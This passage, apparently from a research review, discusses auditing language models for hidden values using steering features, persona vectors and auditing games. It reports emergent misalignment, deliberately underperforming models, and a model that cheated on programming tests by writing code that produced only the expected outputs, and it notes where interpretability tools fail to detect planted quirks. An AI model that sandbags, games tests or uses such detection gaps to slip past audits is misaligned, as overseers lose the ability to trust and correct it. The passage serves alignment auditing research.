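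To check the selection, they also steered three of the models with 50 random features from the same lists of 200. At the best setting for each feature, the average rates of misaligned answers were as follows.

| Model | Selected features | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

Selecting features by hand clearly worked. A feature's rank didn't predict how well it would steer the model, so a person had to recognise the important features from their descriptions. Vetter and colleagues knew what to look for partly because Wang and colleagues had already found personas and sarcasm in GPT-4o. Vetter and colleagues' study is good evidence that those categories apply to other models, but a weaker test of whether someone could discover them without a hint.

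*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) examines whether the persona causes the misalignment or only describes it afterwards. It identifies a small set of persona directions before training any misaligned model, then tests them against random directions. It concludes that the persona existed before the harmful training, which then made use of it.

### Persona vectors

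Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) instead start with a trait that the researcher names. Their method needs only a description of the trait in words, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. The model answers questions once when instructed to show the trait and once when instructed not to. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations for the two sets of answers. Researchers can use it to steer the model or monitor how strongly the trait is present.

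Researchers can extract a vector for a trait from a model that lacks the trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted vectors for four traits from early versions of OLMo-3-7B, long before it became an assistant, and the vectors still steered the finished assistant. More useful evidence that a model has a trait is how far its ordinary activations lie along the vector, and whether that changes. The vectors may also partly capture compliance, as Han and colleagues' prompted vectors did, because they come from answers the model was instructed to give.

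A persona vector for malice would probably have detected the change in GPT-4o, with much less compute than a dictionary of 2.1 million features. But a researcher would first have had to think to test for malice in a model trained on bad car advice. One solution is to test for many traits at once. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) uses a list of 53, including "opportunistic", "curious" and "ethical".

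A long list covers more traits but also produces more false alarms. If each of 53 independent tests has a 5% chance of reporting a change that isn't there, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵³, or about 93%. Feature dictionaries have the same problem on a larger scale. In the models Vetter and colleagues studied, at least 7% of features changed after training, which would be about 9,000 features in a dictionary of 131,000.

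AuditBench doesn't penalize wrong guesses, so an investigator can be wrong nine times out of ten and still succeed. In a different game described by Kocher and colleagues, auditors had to pick out two deliberately underperforming models from a group that also included three normal ones, and they classified only one of the five correctly. A fair comparison of persona vectors and sparse autoencoders would likewise include models with nothing planted in them, and would require investigators to write their list of traits before seeing any of the models.

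### Are planted values easier to find?

Planted values may leave unusually clear traces. Szablewski and colleagues tested this by training small models to have one of three quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in conversations about the military. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that all versions within a model family showed the quirk about equally often. If ease of detection depended only on the strength of the behaviour, the quirk should have been about equally easy to find in every version.

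The training method made a large difference. In one version, the researchers worked the quirk into the data that the model's developers had used for post-training, which is closer to how a model would acquire a value naturally. These models were often among the hardest to interpret. The researchers also trained new models to imitate the answers of models that already had a quirk. An investigator using an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about activations, found the quirk 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models and 16.3% of the time in the imitating models.

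Sparse autoencoders gave so little useful signal that the researchers left them out of the main results. The tools that worked generally needed the original model for comparison. The models tested had only about a billion parameters and harmless quirks, so the figures may not carry over to larger models or more important values. Still, the results are a good reason to distrust any ranking of tools based on only one way of planting a value. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) argues that researchers should also check that a model organism keeps its general abilities and that its activations look natural.

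Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested similar tools on behaviours that nobody had deliberately trained into a model. For example, Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for a short random-number function in 26 of 30 answers when the inputs were called "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were called "a" and "b". The researchers collected many such cases and asked an agent to predict whether a given change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour.

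The agent did no better with a sparse autoencoder, or with either of two tools that describe activations in words, than with the conversation alone. All three tools had been useful in games with planted behaviours. They often described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected the two. One tool's output included an explicit statement of the cause in only 0.6% of the cases in which the change mattered.

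The same tools might still be able to find a natural value. The questions were about what caused particular unexpected behaviours, not what a model values in general, and the agent wasn't allowed to use steering, the method Wang and colleagues used to confirm their persona features. But the result shows that we can't assume success in auditing games will carry over to ordinary models.

### Values that nobody can describe

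In AuditBench, the agent sometimes missed the answer even when it had the right evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that checking a hypothesis is much easier than coming up with it.

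That step would be even harder for a value without a name. Auditing games have mostly avoided this problem, because whoever plants a value through documents or instructions has to describe it first. The investigator can then win by finding roughly the same description. A sparse autoencoder may have an advantage over a list of human categories because it might reveal something no one had thought to describe, but these games can't test that.

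Researchers could design a game that does, by training a preference into a model from pairs of answers alone, without describing it. As the chess experiments suggest, investigators could then win by predicting the model's choices in new cases, even if they couldn't explain those choices.
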